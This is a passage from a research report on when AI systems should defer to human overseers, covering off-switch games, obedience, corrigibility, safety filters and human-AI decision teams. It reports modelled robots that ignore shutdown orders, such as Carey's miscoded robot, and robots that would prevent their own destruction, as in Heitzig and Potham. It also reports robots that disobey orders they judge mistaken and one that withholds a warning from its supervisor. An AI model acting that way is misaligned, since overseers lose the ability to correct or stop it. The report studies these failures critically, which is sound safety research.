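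The fixed chance of error comes from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), which also lets the chance differ between good and bad actions. This is useful for thinking about automation bias. Someone who approves everything is right about every good action and wrong about every bad one, so deferring to her is worth the same as acting alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, the person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. Someone who errs 20% of the time when the stakes are 10 would then err about one time in a million when the stakes are 100. This seems far too optimistic for a hospital, where a nurse who has not noticed a faulty reading is no more likely to notice it because the dose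 is lethal.

"The Off-Switch Game" accepts that some people should not have the off switch, such as a toddler alone in a self-driving car. It also warns designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Such a robot would defer more often but be less useful, and it would lose more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. The game always gives the whole decision to either the person or the robot, and combining their judgments is a separate problem.

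### Orders and obedience

In the off-switch game, the person can only allow or stop what the robot proposes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), she instead tells the robot which action to take at each step, and the robot chooses whether to take it. They share a reward, which is a weighted sum of features of the action. For an insulin pump, the features might be the risk of low blood sugar, the risk of high blood sugar and the number of alarms at night. Only the person knows the weights, so the robot has to infer them from her orders. To simplify the mathematics, most of the analysis assumes that the robot's actions do not affect which situations come next.

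A rational person always orders the best action, while a noisily rational person orders an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value to her. She usually orders good actions and rarely terrible ones, but her orders become more random as β grows.

Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the average extra reward it earns compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so it can never do better than the person commanding it.

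The best possible robot uses the orders so far to work out how likely each set of weights is, then chooses the action that is best for the average weights. In every round, this robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one (Theorem 1). Any robot whose estimate of the weights converges on the truth eventually gains the largest possible advantage over an obedient robot, and by then it follows an order only if the order is the best one (Theorem 2). The best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is rational (Theorem 3). A rational person's latest order is best under every set of weights that could explain her orders, so the robot has no reason to depart from it. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise some of her mistakes.

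In the off-switch example, a robot can do better by disobeying a person who often makes mistakes. Suppose it proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are good, and a good action gains as much as a bad one loses. A person who errs 20% of the time will say "stop" 260 times, and 180 of those orders will be mistakes, so the robot should carry on. A person who errs 5% of the time will say "stop" 140 times, and 95 of those orders will be right, so the robot should stop. The robot can eventually gain more from disobeying more erratic people, but it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are weaker evidence of it.

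### When the robot's model is wrong

These theorems assume that the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when it does not, using ten possible actions and ten features that the person cared about. A robot whose model lacked some of those features obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience but still reached the full advantage eventually.

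Suppose a doctor halves a patient's insulin because the patient is about to fast before surgery, and the software has no feature for fasting. The order looks like a mistake, so the software gives the full dose. Software with a dozen irrelevant features would probably find some set of weights under which the order made sense, and would follow it.

How the robot estimates the weights also matters. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable. It has two properties that the theoretically best robot lacks. It follows a noisily rational person's first order whenever any other robot that acts on estimated weights would, and its behaviour does not change if it misjudges how erratic that person is.

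Milli and colleagues use the first property to detect missing features. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and calculates what fraction of them it would have followed if each had been the first order it received. If that fraction is noticeably below 100%, the robot's model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were. However, it checks only at the start, so it would miss a feature that begins to matter later.

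"Should Robots be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should lean towards obedience until their models of people are good enough. This seems sensible, though the evidence comes from simulated people whose mistakes follow a mathematically convenient formula.

A robot that reasons about whether to obey is most dangerous when its reasoning is faulty. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gave a robot a 10% chance of a programming error that reversed a sign in its reward function. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory of robots that learn a person's goals while helping her.) In one case out of 20, the robot ignored the order to shut down because it wrongly calculated that carrying on was better, and it caused a loss of 50 in a game where nobody could gain more than 2.

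When Carey made shutdown a fixed rule that the robot followed regardless of its calculations, the game was worth playing again. The rule failed if the robot could avoid situations where the person could press the button. Carey would rather have shutdown depend on one small module that engineers have verified than on all the robot's beliefs and goals being right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a related proof that no single reward can produce all the behaviour researchers want from a machine that accepts correction, and proposes ranking safety goals strictly above the task.

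### The cost and meaning of a question

Asking takes the person's time. If each question lowers the payoff by c, then at p = 0.9 and e = 0.05 the robot should ask only when c is below 0.5. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a household robot that checks with its owner before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate, which makes it safe but nearly useless. Asking about whole plans would save time, but people judge long plans less accurately than single steps, so e would rise.

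According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every step in long chains of actions by an AI agent. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by risk and reversibility, and relaxing the requirements for agents that prove reliable. This fits the off-switch model, in which a higher p makes deferral less valuable. But an agent's good record in one set of conditions is weak evidence about p in another.

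The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system her computer has, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

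| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its aims. If it could tell her which code it had, it could always defer to her, and she would run only matching code, for an average of 2. But in some versions of the game, giving her more information or letting the assistant send only a limited message makes the best assistant ask less often.

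*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which a robot does not ask a question that would help. A warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The supervisor cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A fast retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, for an expected value of +49, so she would approve it. The robot therefore has no reason to accept the penalty for asking, and the load probably falls.

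If she and the robot both understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard, its question would warn her and she would stop the retrieval. A system that asks permission for everything cannot warn anyone this way. An insulin adviser that needs approval for every dose has this drawback, unless it also marks doubtful doses.

Machines might learn when to ask for help, and people might learn when to intervene. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extended the off-switch game to many rounds and proved that, under certain conditions on the rewards, extra autonomy that benefits the robot cannot harm the person. In one simulation, the researchers trained a robot to cross a grid and then added lava. The robot learned to ask for help near the lava, and the simulated supervisor learned to step in there. The final route avoided the lava, even though the supervisor only chose at random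 among safe moves.

That result is encouraging for changed conditions, but the pair learned from penalties for violations, and a hospital cannot let patients die while its staff and software learn to work together. A second test used tasks such as controlling smart locks and making trades. A language model played the human supervisor, so the results may not hold for real people.

### Refusals and the last word

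If a machine may refuse orders, someone has to decide which refusals are final. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should give reasons for every refusal, and that users should be able to override some refusals if they accept liability. They sort the reasons as follows:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
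|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to other people or the surroundings | No |
| Damage to the machine | In an emergency |
| The order is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| The machine has a more efficient use of its time | In an emergency |

The main principle is that users can accept risks for themselves but not for bystanders. A passenger racing to hospital could therefore force a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn if the turn endangered nobody else.

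The scheme gives awkward results in two of its examples. In one, a robot guide dog refuses to lead its blind owner in front of a car running a red light. Slavkovik and colleagues say the owner should have no override here, although their table allows one when the danger is to the user. In the other, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. The user could apparently override that refusal by accepting liability, although the victims would be other people.

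In a hospital, the doctor is the user and the patient is somebody else, so a literal reading would let a dosing system permanently refuse a doctor's order. That would be a mistake if the system didn't account for a feature such as whether the patient was fasting. Allowing an override when a second doctor agrees would be safer, and closer to Milli and colleagues' recommendation to lean towards obedience.

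In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to avoid having to learn what people want. Their robot aims to keep people able to achieve a wide range of goals, whichever ones they actually have. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so going from four goals to eight adds one bit. The total across people gives extra weight to those with the least power.

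Such a robot would sometimes ask for confirmation, because an order might be a mistake. In one example, where the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, it asks once before it obeys. It would usually let people pause it, but not if it expected them to pause it too often or if they depended on it too heavily. It would usually prevent its own destruction, because being destroyed would permanently deprive people of its help.

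This last result is worrying for safety-critical work because people depend heavily on machines such as ventilators and pumps. They most need an off switch when the machine's estimate of its own usefulness is wrong. Heitzig and Potham derived these behaviours from toy models and call for independent attempts to break the approach.

### Safety filters

The single small verified module that Carey prefers resembles the "safety filters" and "runtime assurance" systems that control engineers already use. A capable controller, perhaps a neural network that nobody fully understands, runs the system while a monitor checks what the controller is about to do. If the monitor predicts that the system will leave a safe set of states, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers must verify the monitor and the backup but not the capable controller. Lui Sha described an early version, the Simplex architecture,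 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Some fighter jets have a system of this kind that overrides the pilot to avoid hitting the ground.

The safe set has to exclude states in which an accident has not happened yet but is unavoidable. A car heading towards a wall one metre away at motorway speed is undamaged, but no backup can prevent the crash. A state is safe only if the backup can keep the system out of danger from then on.

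For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup is full braking. At speed v and deceleration b, the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a dry road, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car can travel two more metres before the brakes come on, so the monitor has to intervene 27 metres from the obstacle.

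Some filters adjust a command instead of replacing the controller. Let h be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, so the car is safe while h is at least zero. A control barrier function limits how fast h may fall, usually by requiring h's rate of change to be at least −αh for some positive number α. The car can approach quickly while h is large, but the limit tightens as h nears zero.

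All this requires a known safe set and a model of the dynamics, which describes how the system responds to each command. On ice, the same car might decelerate at only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres to stop. A monitor designed for a dry road would not brake until the car was 27 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 62 km/h. The safety proof would be mathematically correct, but only for a dry road. Engineers could design for ice all year round and have the monitor intervene at 102 metres, but then the car would brake constantly in ordinary traffic.

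Insulin pumps have the same problem. Some commercial pumps suspend insulin when their software predicts low blood sugar within about half an hour. Suspension is an imperfect backup because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, and a patient who goes too long without any can become dangerously ill. The monitor therefore has to account for earlier doses and the patient's response to insulin, which high-dose steroids can change within a day.

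For many decisions, nobody can define a safe set. A filter that keeps a drug dose below a limit, for example, cannot check whether the diagnosis behind the prescription is right.

### When conditions change

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct, an assumption that is the most likely to fail when conditions change. In the example with equal stakes, deferring is worth 10(1 − p − e) more than acting. Suppose a new group of patients lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5 without the robot detecting it, while the person still errs 20% of the time. Greater uncertainty should make the robot more cautious, but it still uses 0.9 and goes on acting alone. It calculates an expected gain of 8 each time, but its actual gain averages zero, whereas deferring would have gained 3 on average.

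Freedman and Gleave discuss the problem of "fully updated deference", in which a robot that has learned all it can from a person has no uncertainty left and so no reason to defer to her. That may be fine if the robot learned her wishes correctly, but if it did not, or if her wishes have since changed, it may treat her objections as mistakes.

The person may also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. If her error rate rises to 0.4, deferring is worth only 1, and if it rises above 0.5, switching off is better. A change in conditions therefore favors deferring over acting only if it lowers the machine's accuracy by more than it raises the person's error rate. The models cannot be used to predict which will happen, because p and e are inputs that somebody has to measure.

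The models also treat p and e as independent, but if Bainbridge is right about operators losing practice, a high p tends to raise e. When conditions change and p falls, e may already be too high for deferral to help much.

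## Formal models of when a human and an AI together beat either alone

In the off-switch game, either the robot or the person makes each decision. When an AI advises a doctor, by contrast, there are two opinions about the same patient. The doctor and the AI can do better together than either alone only if someone can tell which opinion is right when they differ.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each check 100 scans for tumours. The doctor is right on 80 and the AI on 85. Their errors are independent, meaning the AI is as likely to be right on the scans the doctor gets wrong as on those she gets right. Both are then right on 68 scans, only the AI on 17, only the doctor on 12, and neither on 3.

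The doctor and the AI agree on 71 scans. Both are wrong on three of these, but their answers don't show which three, so any gain has to come from the other 29. A perfect judge of those disagreements would reach 97 correct answers, while a coin toss would give 82.5 on average, which is worse than the AI alone. The AI is right on 17 of the 29, so the doctor has to pick the right side more than 17 times to beat it. Her first answer was right on 12, so her correct switches to the AI's answer must outnumber her mistaken ones by at least six.

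The possible gain also depends on how far the errors overlap, even if neither party's accuracy changes:

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Only AI right | Only doctor right | Neither right | Perfect judge | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 82.5 |
| Independent | 68 | 17 | 12 | 3 | 97 | 82.5 |
| All the AI's errors are also the doctor's | 80 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 85 | 82.5 |

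In the last row, the AI is right in all five disagreements. The doctor's best strategy is to agree with it every time, so more skill or training would not make the pair better than the AI alone.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses the same breakdown. It calls the cases that only the human gets right the "opportunity" in handing decisions from the AI to the human, and the cases that only the AI gets right the "risk". It measures overlap as the share of cases both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent, which is 12 percentage points in the last row (15% instead of 3%). A hospital that knows only the two accuracy figures, 80% and 85%, cannot tell which row it is in unless it also records who was wrong on which scan.

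### Why no fixed rule is always safe

An obvious way to settle a disagreement between a human and an AI is to ask each how confident they are. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patients they give a 70% chance of illness turn out to be ill. If both forecasters are calibrated, a hospital could average their probabilities or follow the more confident one.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities from a human and an AI into yes-or-no answers will in some cases be less accurate than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always defers to the same one.

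A small invented example, built in the way their proof suggests, shows how this happens. Of 32 patients, three are ill:

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 10% | Ill |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | Healthy |
| 27 | 0% | 10% | Healthy |

Both the doctor and the AI are calibrated, since three of the doctor's five patients at 60% are ill, as are three of the AI's 30 patients at 10%. If each treats anyone above 50% as ill, the doctor makes two mistakes and the AI makes three. A rule that follows the more confident side agrees with the AI on the ill patients, because 10% is further from 50% than 60% is. It sends all three home, which makes three mistakes. Averaging gives those patients 35%, with the same result. If we add 32 more patients for whom the doctor and the AI swap roles, the doctor and the AI each make five mistakes over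 all 64 patients, and each rule makes six.

A perfect rule exists for these patients, because everyone with one estimate of 60% and one of 10% is ill. But neither party could know this from its own record, however well calibrated it was. Finding the rule would require past cases that show both estimates and the outcome, and even then the rule could fail at another hospital with a different mix of patients.

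The theorem has one exception. A calibrated forecaster who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% is never wrong, so following them is always safe. A hospital could therefore let one party decide and have the other step in only to catch obvious errors, such as when a doctor sees that the AI has read the wrong patient's scan. A probability of 95% is not enough, because it is an average over many cases and may be badly wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees. Real people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so in practice this arrangement is only approximately safe.

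The theorem shows that every rule performs badly on some set of cases, but not that such cases are common. It also depends on measuring performance by correct yes-or-no answers. If the measure is squared error instead, the average of the two probabilities never does worse than the worse forecaster.

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that make combinations work elsewhere. The first is that the parties err independently. If three jurors do so and are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. But AI systems often learn from labels that doctors wrote, so a doctor's errors and an AI's may not be independent. The second condition is having data on how the two parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth.

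### Learning to defer

Learning to defer uses such data to decide who should handle each case. In the version that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed, a computer trains two functions. A classifier predicts the answer, and a rejector decides whether to use that prediction or pass the case to a person. The training tries to minimise the errors of the whole system:

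loss = P(system keeps the case and the classifier is wrong) + P(system defers and the person is wrong)

The best possible rejector defers whenever the person is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that case. Designers can also weight errors differently, so that a missed tumour counts for more than a false alarm, or add a penalty for using the person's time.

To estimate the doctor's chance of being right, the system needs examples that include the scan, the correct diagnosis and the doctor's answer. Data on the classifier alone would show which scans it is likely to get wrong, but not whether the doctor does any better on them. In the last row of the 100-case table, a system with only that data would pass those scans to a doctor who also gets them wrong.

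The loss itself is awkward to minimise because each case counts as either 0 or 1, and neural networks learn by small, smooth improvements. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer and minimise a smooth substitute:

−log P(correct answer) − [if the person was right] log P(defer)

They proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising this leads to the best possible classifier and rejector.

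Training the two functions together lets the classifier specialise. A model too simple to fit every kind of patient can be fitted mainly to those the doctor handles less well. Over 200 sets of simulated data, one version of the method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a method that trains a classifier without regard to the expert and then compares confidence.

The gain was smaller with more realistic data. In one test on recognising small photographs, a simulated human drew answers at random from those of real annotators and was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system reached 96.3%, with the AI answering about half the images and getting 99.2% of those right. The method that compares confidence reached 95.1%, no better than the human alone.

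Human answers are expensive to collect. Suppose a doctor is right on 95% of a certain kind of scan and the AI on 93%. By a rough calculation, it would take about 1,100 scans of that kind to clearly distinguish the difference from chance, and a hospital sees many kinds of scan. For the photographs, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers to 5,000 images and trained a model to predict the human's errors on 50,000 more. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proposes choosing the most informative cases for the human to answer.

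A combination can also do worse than either party on a measure it was not designed to minimise. Mozannar and Sontag tested the confidence-comparison method on tweets, using a simulated moderator. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points. The gap was 3 points for the moderator alone and 45 points for the two combined.

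### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Learning to defer helps little when a model is new and has no track record on the task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when a person can still be sure of benefiting from such a model.

The main model assumes that the quantity to forecast, θ, such as the effect of a drug, follows a normal distribution. The human's forecast H and the AI's forecast A are each a multiple of θ plus a normally distributed error, and the two errors may be correlated. H is scaled to be the human's best estimate of θ. The human knows how θ, H and A vary together, except for the covariance between A and θ, which measures how well the AI's forecasts track the truth. This fits scientific work reasonably well, since a researcher can easily ask a model for hundreds of forecasts and compare them with her own, but needs an experiment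 to find out which forecasts were accurate.

She wants a rule H + bA that has a lower mean squared error than H alone for every quality of AI she considers possible. Byun and Wilder proved that such a rule exists if the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive covariance with the truth and the human's and the AI's errors are not positively correlated. If the errors are negatively correlated, the AI tends to be too low when the human is too high, so a small step towards the AI usually reduces the human's error.

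If the human's and the AI's errors may be positively correlated, the AI may partly repeat the human's mistake. Let δ be the lowest covariance between A and θ that she considers possible, and let γ be the highest covariance between the errors that she considers possible. Let u be the share of the variation in θ that her own forecast misses. A guaranteed gain then exists if and only if γ < δu, and the largest reduction in mean squared error that she can guarantee is (δu − γ)²/Var(A).

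For example, let θ and A each have a variance of 1 and let δ be 0.4. The guaranteed cut, as a percentage of the human's own error, is:

| Share of variation the human misses | γ = −0.1 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 20% | 16% | 3% | No guarantee |

When errors are positively correlated, the guarantee disappears first for the most skilled people, the people hospitals and airlines try to employ. The difficulty comes from not knowing how good the AI is. Someone who knew the exact relationship between H, A and θ could gain from any AI whose forecasts gave her new information about θ.

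Byun and Wilder extend the result to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment. Their rule overrides the human only if doing so would help at every level of AI quality she considers possible, a condition that resembles the exception in Peng and colleagues' theorem. They call all these gains "complementarity", but they compare the pair only with the human alone. Their results therefore guarantee what this report calls augmentation, and the AI alone might still do better than the pair.

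They then checked whether real errors meet the condition, using two of OpenAI's 2025 models. GPT-5 answered 181 ForecastBench questions about future events, and GPT-5-mini predicted the results of 43 social science experiments. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on the experiments.

The experiments are probably a better guide than the ForecastBench figure. When an event surprises everyone, all cautious forecasters miss in the same direction, so their errors will be strongly correlated even if they reasoned differently. The human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25 at worst. Rescaling the human forecasts to fit known outcomes reduced the error to 0.154, and adding the AI's forecasts reduced it to 0.153 at best.

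Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models err differently by changing their instructions. They asked for corrections of likely human errors, for new lines of reasoning, or for forecasts without the background information. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task produced a negative correlation. In that case, asking the model for an "unreasonable" prediction, opposite to what typical forecasters would say, moved the correlation on the experiments from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own forecasts became less accurate, but combining them with the human ones cut the error by 6%, a small improvement on the 3% under ordinary instructions. On ForecastBench, the same instruction lowered the correlation only to 0.50.

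Their last test is relevant to changed conditions because it applied a weighted combination of human and AI forecasts to a topic it had not been fitted on. They fitted this combination on all topics but one, then compared it on the omitted topic with a combination fitted on part of that topic. The transferred combination did worse on nine of 14 topics, though several of the differences were tiny. Its error was more than six times as large for experiments on immigration attitudes and on race. It did much better than the other combination on questions about prices, perhaps because it was fitted on more data.

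These figures are noisy because each topic has only about four experiments. More worryingly, Byun and Wilder found no reliable warning sign. They looked at how closely human and AI forecasts moved together, which anyone can check without knowing the truth. On ForecastBench, large changes in this relationship sometimes accompanied large changes in error, but not consistently, and the pattern did not hold for the experiments. A hospital that moved a well-tested combination to a new group of patients might not learn that it had stopped working until the outcomes came in.

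### Updating the rule as conditions change

If outcomes do come in quickly, the rule can adjust to them. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a person and an AI produce a short list of possible answers instead of a single one. A doctor proposes a list of diagnoses, and the software removes unlikely ones and adds likely ones that she left out. Separate thresholds govern removals and additions. After each case, the software receives the correct diagnosis and adjusts one of the thresholds.

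Suppose the hospital lets the software remove the correct diagnosis in 5% of the cases where the doctor listed it. With a step size of 0.02, each such mistake raises the removal threshold by 0.019, which makes the software keep more, and each success lowers it by 0.001. The threshold stays level on average when the software makes one mistake in 20 of these cases. If the patients change and mistakes become more common, the threshold rises until the rate comes back down.

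Noorani and colleagues proved that the long-run error rates reach their targets however the cases, the doctor or the software change, even if the doctor starts writing her lists differently because she has learned what the software is good at. But the guarantee applies only to averages, and it is weak until there have been many cases. With the step size above, the error rate after 1,000 such cases could still be about 10% instead of 5%. A step size of 0.1 would bring it within about one percentage point of the target, but the lists would grow and shrink more erratically. The software might also make many mistakes in the week after a change and still meet the target through excessive caution later, which would not help the patients who came in that week.

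In tests on blurred photographs, human lists of two answers contained the right one 80% of the time. The combined lists averaged 1.5 answers and contained it 90% of the time, while the AI alone needed 1.65 answers for similar coverage. When the blur or the length of the human lists changed partway through, the adjustable thresholds stayed near their targets while fixed ones drifted away. However, no one used the software live. The human lists came from existing annotations, a rule-based diagnostic system for synthetic patient records, or the truth plus random noise.

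People's accuracy also changes during a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Ordinary learning to defer treats a person's reliability as constant. The paper's method adds a memory of the expert's recent successes and failures, so that the system defers fewer cases to the expert when the expert tires.

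They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose fatigue followed a real pattern, exaggerated to make the methods easier to compare. They measured the chance that the system ranks a patient with a given condition above one without it. This rose from 0.79 with ordinary deferral to 0.84 with their method. A simpler version that used only the time step did equally well. In the test on photographs, removing all feedback about the expert lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing the expert's usual pattern, and a hospital might get much of it from a well-designed rota. Feedback became more useful when the expert departed from that pattern.

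The system observes the expert's accuracy only on cases it defers. If it stops sending scans to a radiologist because it estimates that she is too tired, it has no way to detect that she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. They also assume that the cases themselves do not change. If a new scanner made the classifier worse on the same afternoon that the radiologist was tired, the system might take over more cases just as it became less accurate. They accept that this would weaken human oversight and say that experts should be able to override the system.

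### What the models assume about people

These theorems show how much a combination could gain and what would guarantee a gain, but not that people will combine opinions in the way the mathematics requires. Most of the models use a formula to combine opinions, whereas a doctor in a hospital usually does it in her head. Vaccaro and colleagues found that in experiments, such human-AI pairs do worse on average than the better of the two alone.

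Some models therefore include human errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) assumes that people ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a tumour, then reads a scan and raises her estimate to 75%. The AI reads the same scan and also gives 75%. If the doctor treats this as separate evidence, she will raise her estimate to 90%, even though she may have learned nothing new from the AI.

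In this model, the pair can outperform both the human and the AI alone only if the overlap is not too large. With moderate overlap, the AI's ability must also fall within a certain range. A weak AI does more harm through misuse than good, and a very strong one does better without the human. The range narrows as the overlap grows, so an improvement in the AI could turn a useful partnership into one that performs worse than the AI alone.

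Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model trust instead. Their decision-maker ignores the AI when she feels confident. When she is unsure, she follows it with a probability equal to how often it agrees with her in the cases where she is confident. Suppose she is right in half of her unsure cases. An AI that is right in 90% of those cases, but agrees with only 60% of her confident judgments, would raise her accuracy in them to 74%. A less accurate AI, right in only 80% of them, would raise it to 78.5% if it agreed with 95% of her confident judgments.

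Amin and colleagues propose switching between two AI models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to be right where they are unsure. In a test that used real data on human accuracy and confidence but simulated people's responses to advice, this raised the pair's accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI. Their formal model assumes that a confident person would ignore any objection, so agreeing with her does not lower the pair's accuracy. On a real ward, an objection might make a confident doctor look at the scan again, but an AI trained to agree with her would not object.

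## Laboratory experiments on humans advised by AI

Amin and colleagues had to simulate how people respond to advice, but many other researchers have measured it. They usually ask participants to judge cases with known answers, with and without suggestions from an AI system. In most of these experiments, the task and the AI's reliability stay much the same throughout, so the results show how people combine their own judgment with an AI's in stable conditions. In a separate group of experiments, the AI's reliability falls during the task.

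### Average results

Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. These papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and described 106 experiments with 370 results. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means the averages differ by five points.

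| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, human better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

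If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people would score 6.4 points higher with the AI than without it, but the pair would score 2.3 points lower than the better of the two working alone. So on average, the experiments showed augmentation without complementarity, as in the dosing example.

In decision tasks, participants choose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Reading a scan and approving a dose are decisions, so the figure for decision tasks, which is less favorable, is the relevant one for most safety-critical work.

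The largest contrast is between the last two rows, which come from one team that used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

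The participants in the hotel experiment may have had no idea when to trust the AI. Someone who followed it on a random 78% of reviews, and their own opinion on the rest, would also score 69%. Choosing at random like this always gives a score between the person's and the AI's, so it cannot explain the bird result. Participants in that experiment must have chosen between the two opinions with some skill.

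AI systems have improved a great deal since June 2023. If the pattern still holds, more tasks now belong in the last row of the table, where the pair does worse than the AI alone.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular system because the results varied far more than chance would explain. They also mainly reflect systems in which a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, which made up more than 95% of the total. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was slightly positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

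### Feedback and explanations

Designers often try to help people judge advice by showing how confident the AI is or explaining its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most participants had no chance to learn how to use such information. They reexamined the same 74 studies and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

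When participants had both explanations and feedback, the human-AI pair tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone (g = 0.30). When they had explanations without feedback, the pair did worse (g = −0.31). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This pattern makes sense because a highlighted patch on an X-ray shows a doctor what the AI responded to, but she needs to know what was wrong with the patient to learn whether such patches are a reliable sign.

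The evidence for this is thin. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study compared participants who received feedback with similar participants who did not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues allowed for 12 of these differences, one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. They accept, however, that only new experiments could establish the cause. They also think they may have underestimated the benefit, because most studies average over all cases, including early ones where participants had learned little.

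Feedback is much easier to provide in some jobs than in others. A nurse can see the effect of an insulin dose within hours, but a radiologist may never hear about the cancer that another hospital finds two years after she cleared the patient.

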